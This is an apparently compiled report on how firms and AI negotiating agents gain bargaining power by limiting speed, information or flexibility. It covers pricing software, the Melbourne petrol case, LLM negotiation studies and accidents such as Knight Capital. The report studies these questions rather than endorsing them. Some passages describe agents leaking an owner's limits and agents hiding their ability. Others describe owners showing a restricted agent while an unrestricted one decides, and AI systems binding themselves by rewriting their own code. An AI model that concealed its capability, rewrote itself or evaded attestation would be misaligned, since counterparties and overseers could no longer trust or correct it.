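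An owner needs to know a good deal to choose the right false report. In the market example, the best report depends on the rival's cost, and trial and error may not reveal it. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that an owner cannot, in general, learn to steer regret-minimising software to the first-mover outcome without further assumptions about how the software learns. The programs must also reach the predicted equilibrium. They do so on average in Kolumbus and Nisan's market, but *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) reports that similar programs did not in some other games.

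The rival could choose its software with manipulation in mind. Hartline explains that an opponent can push some regret-minimising programs into giving it even more than the first-mover outcome. Programs that meet a stricter standard prevent this. They leave no regret about any particular action, meaning that a program would not have done better by replacing that action with another every time it used it. The manipulator can still get the first-mover outcome, because a program that responds well to a fixed opponent gives that opponent this outcome.

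Rigid and misinformed delegates help in these markets because a firm that sees its rival produce more will produce less. Price competition usually works differently because a firm tends to answer a lower price by lowering its own. Hirokawa and Sasaki cite a 1985 result by Esther Gal-Or that in such games the follower does better than the leader.

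## Do firms profit from slower or less informed pricing software?

In price competition, the follower does better than the leader, but the leader can also earn more than if both firms set prices at the same time. A firm might therefore gain by using software that changes prices slowly, although a faster rival would gain more.

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that five big American online retailers updated their prices at very different speeds. They recorded the prices of seven brands of allergy medicine every hour for about a year and a half, starting in April 2018. Two of the retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two did so once a week. For the same product at the same time, the daily pricer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly pricers charged about 30 per cent more.

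The fast retailers also seemed to monitor the slow ones' prices. In the three days after one of the weekly pricers changed a product's price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for that product 13 per cent more often than usual, and the second fastest did so 34 per cent more often.

### Why unequal speed raises both firms' profits

In a numerical example from Brown and MacKay's 2025 paper, two firms sell similar goods that cost nothing to make. Each firm's sales equal 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price. If they set their prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 0.75.

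Now suppose one firm can change its price only once a week, while the other can respond within minutes. The fast firm's best response to a price p is (2 + p)/3, so it matches a third of any change in the slow firm's price. The slow firm does best by charging 1.14. If the fast firm stayed at 1, this would lower the slow firm's profit to 0.73, but the fast firm raises its price to 1.05 and the slow firm earns 0.76. The fast firm earns 0.82, because the slow firm has raised its price and the fast firm can still charge less.

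The higher price is credible because the slow firm can't change it for a week. If it could also respond within minutes, it would cut its price to 1.02 as soon as its rival settled on 1.05, and the two would keep undercutting each other until prices fell back to 1.

If both firms are slow, or both are fast, neither leads and each earns 0.75. Each firm therefore wants a different speed from its rival, and Brown and MacKay find that firms end up with unequal speeds when they can choose how often to change prices. But in the example, being slow raises profit by less than 2 per cent and being fast raises it by almost 10 per cent, so each firm would rather be the fast one.

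Uncertainty about demand makes the slow role even less attractive. Suppose the 1 in the demand formula is an average, and the slow firm must set its price before it learns the actual value. Its small gain disappears once the standard deviation reaches about 13 per cent of the average. In the earlier example of firms choosing output, a rigid delegate was worth having until this figure reached about 35 per cent.

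Brown and MacKay estimated the effect on the allergy market by fitting a model to the five retailers' prices and market shares, then comparing it with a market in which all five set prices at the same time. They found that unequal pricing speed raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, and lowered consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond the price they pay) by 4 per cent. These estimates depend on the assumption that the theory is correct. The weekly pricers may also charge more because their customers compare prices less, which would produce a similar price gap without any commitment.

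Being slow may well have raised the slow retailers' profits, but nothing suggests that they chose to be slow in order to soften competition. Brown and MacKay point instead to the cost of new systems, old software designed for physical shops, and the way frequent price changes would complicate marketing and stock management.

German petrol stations fit the theory less well. Brown and MacKay note that where two stations competed, Assad and colleagues found higher margins only if both had adopted pricing software. If a difference in speed were enough, margins should also have risen when only one station adopted the software. Brown and MacKay suggest that collusion, or commitment by both stations, may explain the German result.

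### Software that learns slowly on purpose

A firm can also slow down how its software learns. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study firms that choose a learning rate for their software and then leave it alone. Each firm can charge a high price or a low one, with these profits (the first firm's profit comes first):

| First firm | Second firm charges high | Second firm charges low |
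|---|---|---|
| Charges high | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| Charges low | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

Charging the low price is better for each firm whatever its rival does. Each firm's program keeps a probability of charging the high price and gradually shifts it in whichever direction raises current profit. If x and y are the two firms' probabilities, and γ1 and γ2 are their learning rates, then

- x falls at the rate (γ1/2) × (2 − y), and
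- y falls at the rate (γ2/2) × (2 − x).

The term 2 − y is the first firm's gain from charging low instead of high. It is 1 if the rival is sure to charge high and 2 if the rival is sure to charge low. A firm whose software moves quickly towards the low price therefore makes its rival's software move faster too, which shortens the profitable period when the rival still charges the high price.

Both programs end up charging the low price whatever their learning rates, but the firms care about the profits they make before then, and they value earlier profits more. If the programs start at x = y = 0.9, the discount rate is 1 and the rival's learning rate is 1, the first firm does best with a learning rate of about 0.908. If both firms choose their rates strategically, each settles on about 0.479.

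In this example, a firm gains almost nothing by slowing down alone. Reducing its rate from 1 to 0.908 raises its discounted profit by less than 0.1 per cent. But each firm's best rate is lower when its rival's is lower, and when both rates are 0.479, each firm earns about 4.3, compared with 2.5 when both are 1. At 0.479 they take about twice as long to reach the low price, so their customers pay more in the meantime.

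A firm can profit from slower software only if charging the low price instead of the high one gains it less against a high-price rival than against a low-price one. In the example, these gains are 1 and 2. If undercutting a high-price rival earned 11 instead of 9, the first gain would be 3, and a faster program would always be better. A firm that moved to the low price quickly would slow its rival's move, and both firms would choose the fastest learning rate available.

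A smaller gain against a high-price rival is necessary but not sufficient for slowness to win. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that both firms can settle on slow learning if an undercutting firm also loses enough when its rival drops its price too. In the example, that loss is 10, from 9 to −1. The result holds only for some starting probabilities. The researchers expect the right conditions in markets with limited capacity, loyal customers or tipping points, where failing to match a low price is especially costly.

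As with software that an owner has misinformed, the rival doesn't need to see the learning rate, but the owner has to keep it fixed. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues also report that firms always prefer faster learning near a stable equilibrium. An owner who could change the rate later would probably be tempted to raise it as prices approached the low level, and a rival who foresaw this would have less reason to be patient.

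### Fast software with a fixed rule

Brown and MacKay's 2025 paper gives a strong argument against slow software. They separate a program's speed from its owner's commitment to leave its pricing rule alone, and find that a firm does far better with both. The table uses the same demand as before and takes each advantage to its limit, so "speed" means an instant response and "commitment" means the firm never changes the rule.

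| What the firm has | Firm's price, rival's price | Firm's profit, rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Commitment without speed | 1.14, 1.05 | 0.76, 0.82 |
| Speed without commitment | 1.05, 1.14 | 0.82, 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93, 2.15 | 1.21, 0.76 |

Commitment alone gives the firm the slow role, and most of the benefit goes to its uncommitted rival. If the firm can also react faster than its rival, it can commit to charging 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and to switching at once to its own most profitable response otherwise. A rival that deviates can earn at most 0.76, by charging 1.14. It earns the same by charging 2.15, so it has no reason to deviate. Brown and MacKay call this coercion. The coercing firm earns more than it would in an equal cartel that maximised joint profit, where each firm would charge 2 and earn 1.

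The software's speed makes the threat effective, but the firm must also commit to its pricing rule for the implied promise to be credible. Once the rival is charging 2.15, the firm could earn about 1.4 by cutting its own price to 1.38, and a rival that expected this would not charge 2.15. The firm therefore gains from limiting its own power to rewrite the rule, but the software that carries out the rule should be as quick and well informed as possible.

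The rival in this model cares only about its current profit, which rules out ordinary collusion. It doesn't need to know that it faces an algorithm. In one version, it sees only its own prices and profits and gradually adjusts its price towards whatever earns more. When the rival tries a lower price, the fast software lowers its price too, so the cut looks unprofitable and the rival learns to charge more.

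Fast rules can also raise prices when both firms use them. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) models two sellers who choose rules that respond quickly to each other's prices and who can revise those rules only occasionally. Suppose there are two possible prices, and one seller's rule is to always charge the low one. The other seller can adopt a rule that copies its competitor's last price. When the first seller can next revise its rule, it does best to copy as well and start with the high price, so both end up charging the high price. With more than two prices, both sellers still earn more than they would under ordinary competition. Fast rules at both firms would fit the German evidence better than a difference in speed does.

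Even a fast pricing rule can do harm if it is fixed and nobody monitors it. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's. Each round of updates raised the prices by about 27 per cent, until the book was priced at nearly $24 million.

### A petrol retailer that lost sight of its rivals

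The best market evidence comes from Melbourne, where a legal settlement left one petrol retailer less informed than its competitors. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) uses the settlement as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some firms much as an experimenter might.

Australia's five largest petrol retailers shared the price at every station through a private service, Informed Sources, every 15 or 30 minutes. The competition authority sued in 2014, alleging that the service helped them coordinate prices. In the settlement, Coles, one of the five, agreed to leave the service, and it lost access in April 2016. It also agreed not to use any similar service for five years, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026).

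The authority expected more competition. But Informed Sources immediately sent people to record Coles's prices by hand, at 75 stations a day at first and later at 98. Coles could no longer follow its rivals closely, and this limit was credible because they could still see most of its prices and Coles could not simply rejoin the service.

Byrne and colleagues found that Coles began to change its prices less often, while its rivals changed theirs as often as before. Petrol prices in Melbourne jump every few weeks and then drift down as stations undercut each other. Coles stations had typically cut their prices 1.7 times in the first tenth of this cycle, but now cut them 0.5 times. The average margin between retail and wholesale prices over the cycle rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its large rivals, an increase of about half.

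| | Simple model | Estimate for Melbourne |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the less informed firm | up 12.5% | up 4% |
| Profit of better informed firms | up 56% | up 38–77% |

In the table's model, two firms at opposite ends of a street set prices either in turn or at the same time. The estimates follow the same pattern, with Coles gaining much less than its rivals because many drivers went elsewhere. In surveys of Melbourne drivers, the share who usually bought from Coles fell from 44 per cent in 2015 to 30 per cent in 2017. Together, the retailers earned about A$33 million more a year, or roughly A$24 for each household with a car.

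The evidence on prices is much stronger than the evidence that Coles gained. The price data cover hundreds of stations every day, while the profit estimates rely on surveys of fewer than 200 Melbourne drivers each. If Coles's true share in 2017 were about one percentage point lower than the survey suggested, its gain would disappear.

UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports research showing that before the settlement the retailers had used the platform to coordinate prices, which raised margins by about 30 per cent over seven years. Some of the later increase might therefore reflect better coordination. But after Coles left the platform, its prices moved less closely with its rivals' and it changed them less often, which fits commitment better than coordination.

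Byrne and colleagues describe Coles's position as strategic ignorance, although Coles gave up the data to settle a lawsuit, and nobody has shown that it did so to influence its rivals. They ask why no retailer had left voluntarily if leaving was profitable. One answer is that each would prefer another to leave, because the firms that stay gain more. Another is that the gain from leaving is small when drivers readily switch stations to save money. The case shows that an imposed restriction can soften competition, but it gives little reason to expect firms to adopt one voluntarily.

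Restricting a second retailer might have undone the effect. *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2024) models retailers that each want prices to rise but don't want to go first, because the first to raise its price loses customers until the others follow. One uninformed retailer can still lead, since everyone else sees its increase and responds quickly. If two large retailers cannot see each other's prices, neither can count on the other to follow. In the model, prices then stay low if going first would lose a retailer enough business.

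### Players who could hand over their pricing

In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, restriction was a deliberate choice. The 300 participants were divided equally among three treatments and played in pairs as competing firms, choosing prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was no more than 4, and split equally if the prices were the same. Everyone played five games against changing opponents, and each game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing after each round.

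In one treatment, people set all their own prices. In the other two, they could adopt a pricing program at the start of each game. Adoption was binding for the whole game in one of these treatments, but people could override the program in any round in the other. The program charged 4 in the first round. After that, it charged 4 if both firms had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round, and 1 otherwise. An opponent who undercut it with a price of 3 would earn 180 instead of 120 in that round but at most 30 in the next, so cooperating was more profitable. Participants had practised against the program beforehand.

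Between 45 and 86 per cent of players adopted the program, depending on the treatment and the game. Adoption averaged about 53 per cent when it was binding and 82 per cent when players could override the program, and it fell over time in both treatments. By the last game, the lower of the two firms' prices averaged about 3.1 when people set all the prices themselves, 2.7 when adoption was binding and 2.2 when players could override the program.

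When both players made a binding choice to adopt the program, they charged 4 in every round and earned 120 each. Pairs who both adopted the program but could override it earned only 69 each. When the program recommended a price of 1 as punishment, these players often charged more. This prolonged the punishment, because the program returned to 4 only after both had charged 1.

Players who were bound to the program often faced an opponent who hadn't adopted it. The bound player then earned 57 on average, and the opponent earned 95. This was still slightly more than the 50 each earned when neither adopted, so being bound raised a player's average earnings whatever the opponent did. But in about a third of these mixed pairs, the free player repeatedly undercut the program and then charged 1 to restore cooperation. Bound players earned only 21 a round in those pairs, compared with 90 in the others.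 The undercutting also lost the free players money, and Normann and colleagues conclude that these players cared about beating their opponents.

Bound players therefore faced a risk that the simple theory leaves out by assuming that opponents care only about their own profits. Firms may be less spiteful than people in a laboratory. The players also had to work out from prices whether their opponent had adopted the program, so an announced commitment might have done better. The program saw every price and responded in the next round, so it was neither slow nor uninformed. The experiment therefore tests whether people will give up control of their prices, and it leaves open whether they would choose software that reacts slowly or sees less.

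## Would people and companies hold back the AI agents that negotiate for them?

The pricing program in Normann and colleagues' experiment followed one short rule, which players knew before they adopted the program. The AI agents that now bargain for people and companies are much harder to predict. They run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text, and their instructions are ordinary sentences that the owner can rewrite at any time. Walmart already uses such agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

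An owner could hold an agent back by running it on a weaker model, keeping data from it, capping what it may agree to, or cutting off its contact with the owner. As with other delegates, such a limit commits the owner only if the other side can see and respond to it and the owner can't quickly lift it.

### What the other side can see

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. Some agents used a weaker model, but the participants did not know this until the end, so the weakness could not have worked as a commitment.

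The other side might guess an agent's ability from its offers, but an owner can make a capable agent look weak. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) models agents that use less than their full computing power, which makes them harder for opponents to predict. If opponents expect agents to hold back, poor play doesn't prove that an agent is limited.

Even a visible limit has to last to be effective. The directors in Schelling's example couldn't meet again for months, but the owner of an AI agent can raise its limit in a minute. Suppose waiting costs the seller of the house $100 a day. She can take $16,000 now or wait until the agent's owner can raise the limit to $19,000. Waiting 30 days would use up the extra $3,000, so the limit works only if the owner can't change it for more than 30 days.

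Careful designers also give agents a way to consult their owners. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built a test of 1,764 invented negotiations over things like refunds and deposits. The agent can ask its owner for approval, but asking uses up one turn. This protects the owner from deals he wouldn't want. But it also undermines commitment, which in Schelling's example required the buyer to have no telephone line.

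### What an owner could prove

Secure hardware can produce an attestation, a signed record of which software is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a chat agent that gives users such a record as evidence that it runs with a particular safety check. A bargaining agent could use the same method to show that it runs on an old model or has a fixed spending cap.

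Such records leave gaps. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools, and that the hardware is usually unavailable for models that companies rent over the internet. An inspector can instead rerun the declared model on the recorded inputs and compare the answers, but this would reveal a swapped model only afterwards, perhaps once the deal is signed.

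*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a check just before an agent runs. The check compares the model, the tools and a digital fingerprint of the instructions with an approved version, and blocks the agent if anything differs. So far it exists only as a simulation. It also isn't repeated if the task reaches an agent in another office or organisation, so an owner might show the other side a restricted agent and pass the real decision to an unrestricted one.

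Proving that no second agent exists is even harder, because an attestation describes only the program that produced it. The house seller needs to know that nobody else will come back and offer $19,000. An enforceable penalty for paying more, like the bet in Schelling's example, might convince her better than any inspection of the software.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) lets the owner use as capable an agent as they like and restricts only its actions. The agent must attach to each action a mathematical proof that it respects the contract, and a gatekeeper program blocks any action without a valid proof. In one example, an agent can spend at most 2,000 and disclose information only to a consulate. The parties don't have to trust the agent or know how clever it is. The agent's position is close to that of Schelling's buyer, who knows everything but can't pay more. This is also a reason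 not to weaken the agent, since a provable cap achieves the same thing and gives up less. The owner could still send a second agent under a different contract.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes a way for an agent to prove that it is acting within its authority without revealing private details. A buyer who wants a spending cap to influence the seller would have to reveal the cap, but could keep everything else secret.

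Secure hardware might let an agent prove that it has forgotten something. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) give the example of a shop that meets the same customer on two days. The most he would pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1.

If the shop remembers the customer, it charges him 0.3 on the first day. On the second, it charges 0.6 if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't. He can foresee this, so he buys on the first day only if he would pay at least 0.6, and the shop earns 0.45 on average. A shop that visibly forgets him charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average. The customer loses more than the shop gains when it forgets him, because the average value he gets beyond the price falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

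The shop must also keep no other record of the sale. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also suggest that AI agents might gain an advantage by choosing not to store new data, but they present this as a research question, not something owners already do.

### Shutting out a rival's demands

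The case for limiting what an agent knows is stronger for future AI systems that can bind themselves in ways people can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes two such systems, Alice and Bob, that want the same resource. Before they bargain, each can bind itself to a procedure for choosing its demands, or spend time thinking and preparing. Each can also open or close the channel through which it learns what the other has committed to. They then exchange demands and split the resource if the demands are compatible. Otherwise, each falls back on its alternative, which may be a fight.

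Alice may want to close her channel if she has a good procedure in mind but can't yet prove that she will follow it. Until she can, Bob could commit to a large demand, but this helps him only if she learns of it and gives way. She would close the channel to try to show him that his demand can't influence her.

Suppose the resource is worth 10 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If Alice's channel is open, Bob can commit to demanding 8, and she does best to accept 2. If she has visibly closed it and will demand half, Bob gets 5 by demanding half and nothing by demanding 8, so he demands half. Alice gains for the same reason as the players in Poulsen and Roos's experiment who refused to see the other player's claim.

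DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because Bob might do the same. If the chance that he has already committed to a demand of 8 without looking is r, closing the channel gives Alice 5 × (1 − r) on average. Leaving it open gives her 2, so closing it is better for her only if r is below 60 per cent. If each of them also lost 20 when a negotiation failed, r would have to be below 12 per cent.

Both sides also have a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019) called this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*, which considers agents that choose actions only by their expected results. Such an agent will usually give in to a credible threat once it knows about it, so whoever commits first can often dictate terms. The advantage depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in which they act. All of them would do better to learn more before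 committing, but each is tempted to commit while it still knows little.

In a commitment race, ignorance is only a drawback of committing early. An agent that could commit just as early with full information would do better. The closed channel, by contrast, protects Alice by keeping her from learning what Bob has demanded. Kokotajlo's argument therefore gives owners a reason to bind their agents quickly, but not to make them less capable.

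One objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger of committing early and wait. Kokotajlo replies that they may face the incentive to commit before they are wise enough to resist it, and that AI systems could bind themselves more firmly than people can by changing their own code. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

DiGiovanni's model assumes that agents make only fully credible commitments, so it leaves out the difficulty of proving that an agent is limited. It also leaves out reputation and the choices of the people who develop the AI systems. The model shows why an advanced agent might refuse information, but it doesn't predict whether a company would choose a limited agent today.

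### Commitments that respond to the other side

An agent can also resist an early demand while knowing exactly what it is. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. To follow this rule, she must be able to inspect his program and reason about it, so information and ability make her commitment stronger. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar result by Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

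Alice could also commit to refusing large demands some of the time. In the example above, suppose she accepts a demand of 8 with probability 0.6. Bob then expects 4.8 from demanding 8, which is less than the 5 he gets by demanding half, so the rule deters him as effectively as her ignorance would. If he has already locked in 8, she still gets 1.2 on average, whereas closing the channel would have left her with nothing. But the rule has to bind her, because once he has demanded 8 she would rather accept every time.

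*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 online post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent could easily resist such pressure by making its own commitment before predicting the other side's behaviour. A few days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposed solution could keep a dispute from becoming a disaster if the two sides' demands are only slightly incompatible.

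Conditional rules won't prevent every breakdown. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that bargaining can fail because each side has a reason to hide what it knows, and that more capable AI may not solve this by default.

### What abler negotiators earn

Most tests of current agents suggest that a weaker negotiator gets worse terms. In Project Deal, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than agents running on the smaller Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large for items with a median price of $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike for $38.

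The owners barely noticed when they had a weaker agent. Of 28 people who had Opus in one version of the market and the weaker Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. Owners might therefore use weak agents by accident, or to save money, without gaining any credibility.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over a supply contract. When they replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini and kept the same seller, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the most capable.

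But ability doesn't always determine who gets more. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to leading models from other companies. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and performance.

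How Liang and Xu's agents divided the gains depended most on the level of patience in their instructions, which both sides knew. It accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the researchers could explain. An owner might therefore gain a lot by making an agent visibly patient, which changes its goals rather than its knowledge or ability. But the experimenters guaranteed that the stated patience was real, whereas in an ordinary negotiation every owner would claim to be patient.

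The other side's agent may also ignore what it learns. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) told negotiating models that the buyer or the seller was in a strong or weak position, and they mostly failed to adapt. GPT-4.1 nano agreed on $235,000, the best possible price for the seller, in four of six such scenarios. Newer models may respond better, and a proven limit should carry more weight than a description. Still, an owner gains nothing by limiting an agent if the other side's agent ignores the limit.

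Sometimes an agent does better with less information for a reason unrelated to commitment. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had AI agents negotiate the sale of a car. When they told the seller's agent what the buyer cared about most, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 1 is ideal, and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's agent understood the buyer's priorities but tended to give way on them without getting enough in return. With 100 negotiations in each version, the seller's loss could be due to chance, though the buyer's gain probably isn't. An owner with this problem needs to improve the agent's negotiating rather than restrict its information.

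Owners may also choose weaker models because they are cheaper, not to make a threat more credible. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz give an invented example in which two owners choose agents to negotiate a contract. Both pick the cheap model, and one adds a tool for looking up market prices. Each earns 3.90, although they could have earned 3.91 and 4.23 with better models and no tool.

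People may be reluctant to give up control even to a capable agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Zhu, Thain and colleagues had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each player valuing the colours differently. Everyone played three games, one with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with an AI coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with an AI delegate that made moves the player couldn't veto. Players could decline the help on any turn.

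When asked which they would choose for another game, 44 per cent of players picked the adviser and 19 per cent the delegate. Yet groups with access to the delegate gained most, capturing about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains than groups without AI, which captured 54 per cent. The adviser added less than 1 point and the coach about 3. The evidence for the delegate is suggestive at best, because its advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help, and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment.

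All three kinds of help used the same model. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to people who changed or ignored good suggestions, usually to make more cautious trades. Commitment can't explain the difference, because players couldn't see whether others were using AI. But the preference for the adviser suggests many people would resist an agent they couldn't correct, as many players resisted the pricing software in Normann and colleagues' experiment.

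### Keeping a secret from one's own agent

A more ordinary reason for owners to keep information from an agent is that it may repeat what it knows. In Liu's test, 17 language models revealed the owner's limit (the worst terms he would accept) in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations. One agent said its client would take $145 or more, and got exactly $145.

To measure how much revealing the limit hurts an agent, Liu took a simple rule-based agent that captured 70 per cent of the possible gains and added one sentence that disclosed the limit. The agent's share fell to zero. This is close to a worst case, because the opponent was a script that always exploited such a disclosure, and real agents often don't.

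Hiding the limit from the agent would prevent the leak, but this is confidentiality, not commitment, because it works even if the other side believes the agent knows everything. Schelling's buyer wanted the seller to know that he could pay only $16,000, whereas an owner who would pay $20,000 wants to keep that secret.

The two can overlap if an owner gives the agent a false limit. Suppose he would pay $20,000 for a house but tells the agent that $16,000 is the most he can afford. If the agent reveals this and the seller believes it, the leak helps the owner. But sellers will stop believing such statements if they expect owners to lie to their agents. The agent may also turn down a house at $18,000 that the owner would have bought. If the agent can ask him first, he won't lose the house, but the seller then has a reason to hold out for more.

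There seems to be no documented case of an owner weakening an AI agent to make its threats or promises more believable. Outsiders might expect to hear of such cases eventually, because the owner would have to show the limit to the other side, but a private negotiation could keep one hidden. The closest common practice may be the approval rules and human sign-offs that, according to Liang and Xu, commercial purchasing agents operate under. A company could cite such a rule when refusing a higher price, but the refusal would be credible only if the person who signs off is hard to reach or rarely makes exceptions.

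## What would such restrictions cost in safety?

The person who approves an agent's deals can also catch its mistakes. If an owner makes that person hard to reach so that refusals sound firm, mistakes will last longer too. No known accident has come from such a restriction, but three failures of automatic systems show what similar limits can do. They involved a Soviet missile warning system in 1983, two booksellers' pricing programs in 2011 and a stockbroker's trading software in 2012.

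The limits of these systems came from haste, carelessness or bad luck, not from an attempt to make commitments credible. The cases therefore show how the harm happens, but not how often a deliberately restricted agent would cause it.

### Acting on stale or missing facts

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

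Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Old code in the router had once counted the shares traded so that it stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using that code in 2003, moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested what was left. In July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on the old code. When 212 small orders reached the missed server, the switch turned on the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer received a count of the shares traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

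An owner who withholds information from an agent to influence a rival creates a similar gap on purpose. The small bidder in the internet auction knew which report it was giving up, but a buyer's agent that can't receive messages also misses news its owner didn't plan to withhold, such as that the house has burned down.

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011. Staff left test data in a system that quoted prices after a weekend exercise, and the system used the data when trading began on Monday, costing Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that the firm still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

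### Being unable to stop

The missing count started Knight's loss, but it grew so large because Knight had no procedure for halting the router. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop the orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

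Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. The power to intervene is therefore less useful if people don't understand the system, and they may need a simple way to shut it off. But even clumsy intervention was better than none, because at Knight's average rate of loss of about $10 million a minute, a router that nobody could stop would have lost some $4 billion by the end of a full trading day.

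### Two fixed rules meeting

There was no such emergency when Amazon sellers' programs pushed a book's price to nearly $24 million. The programs followed two incompatible rules. The biologist Michael Eisen watched it happen and describes it in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. The book was *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. When his laboratory first noticed the price, used copies started at $35.54 and the cheaper of the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million.

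Each day, one program slightly undercut the other, which then raised its price. The higher price peaked on 18 April. The next day somebody noticed, and the prices of the two copies dropped to $106.23 and $134.97. If the spiral had started from prices like these, it would have taken about 51 rounds, or more than seven weeks, to reach the peak.

Each rule made some sense on its own. A seller with a copy in stock may want to slightly undercut everyone else. Eisen suspects that the second seller had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Either program would have reached a stable price immediately against a competitor with a fixed price, so neither owner could have found the fault by testing only their own program. But a $500 price ceiling in either program would have stopped the spiral within seven rounds.

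This collision did little harm, since buyers could ignore the listings. Collisions between AI agents could do more harm. DiGiovanni applies the idea of incompatible demands to everything from automated trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects. Collisions also become more likely if each owner responds to its rivals' restrictions by restricting its own agent, as the firms choosing rigid delegates did.

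### Being fooled

A less able agent is also easier to fool. In the Soviet case, the weather caused a false alarm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked satellite warnings of a nuclear attack. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a probable explanation. The satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun had lined up so that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The reflection looked like the hot gas behind a missile. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out reflected sunlight, but near the equinox that angle could have the opposite effect.

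Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he believed the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. The detection system didn't take into account why anyone would attack. A year later, the Soviet Union apparently began protecting the system with more information, using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

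Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Several command centres above his would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces planned to retaliate after nuclear explosions on their own territory, not to launch on a satellite warning. Human judgement did prevail, but the system's safety depended on several groups of people who could each reject the alarm.

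A rival who understands an agent's weaknesses can try to fool it. Once Eisen and the people he talked to could predict the booksellers' prices to five significant digits, they began thinking about how to exploit the pricing programs. This is a problem for commitment, because a rigid agent influences a rival only if the rival can see how it will behave. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money even without being tricked.

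### Commitment against oversight

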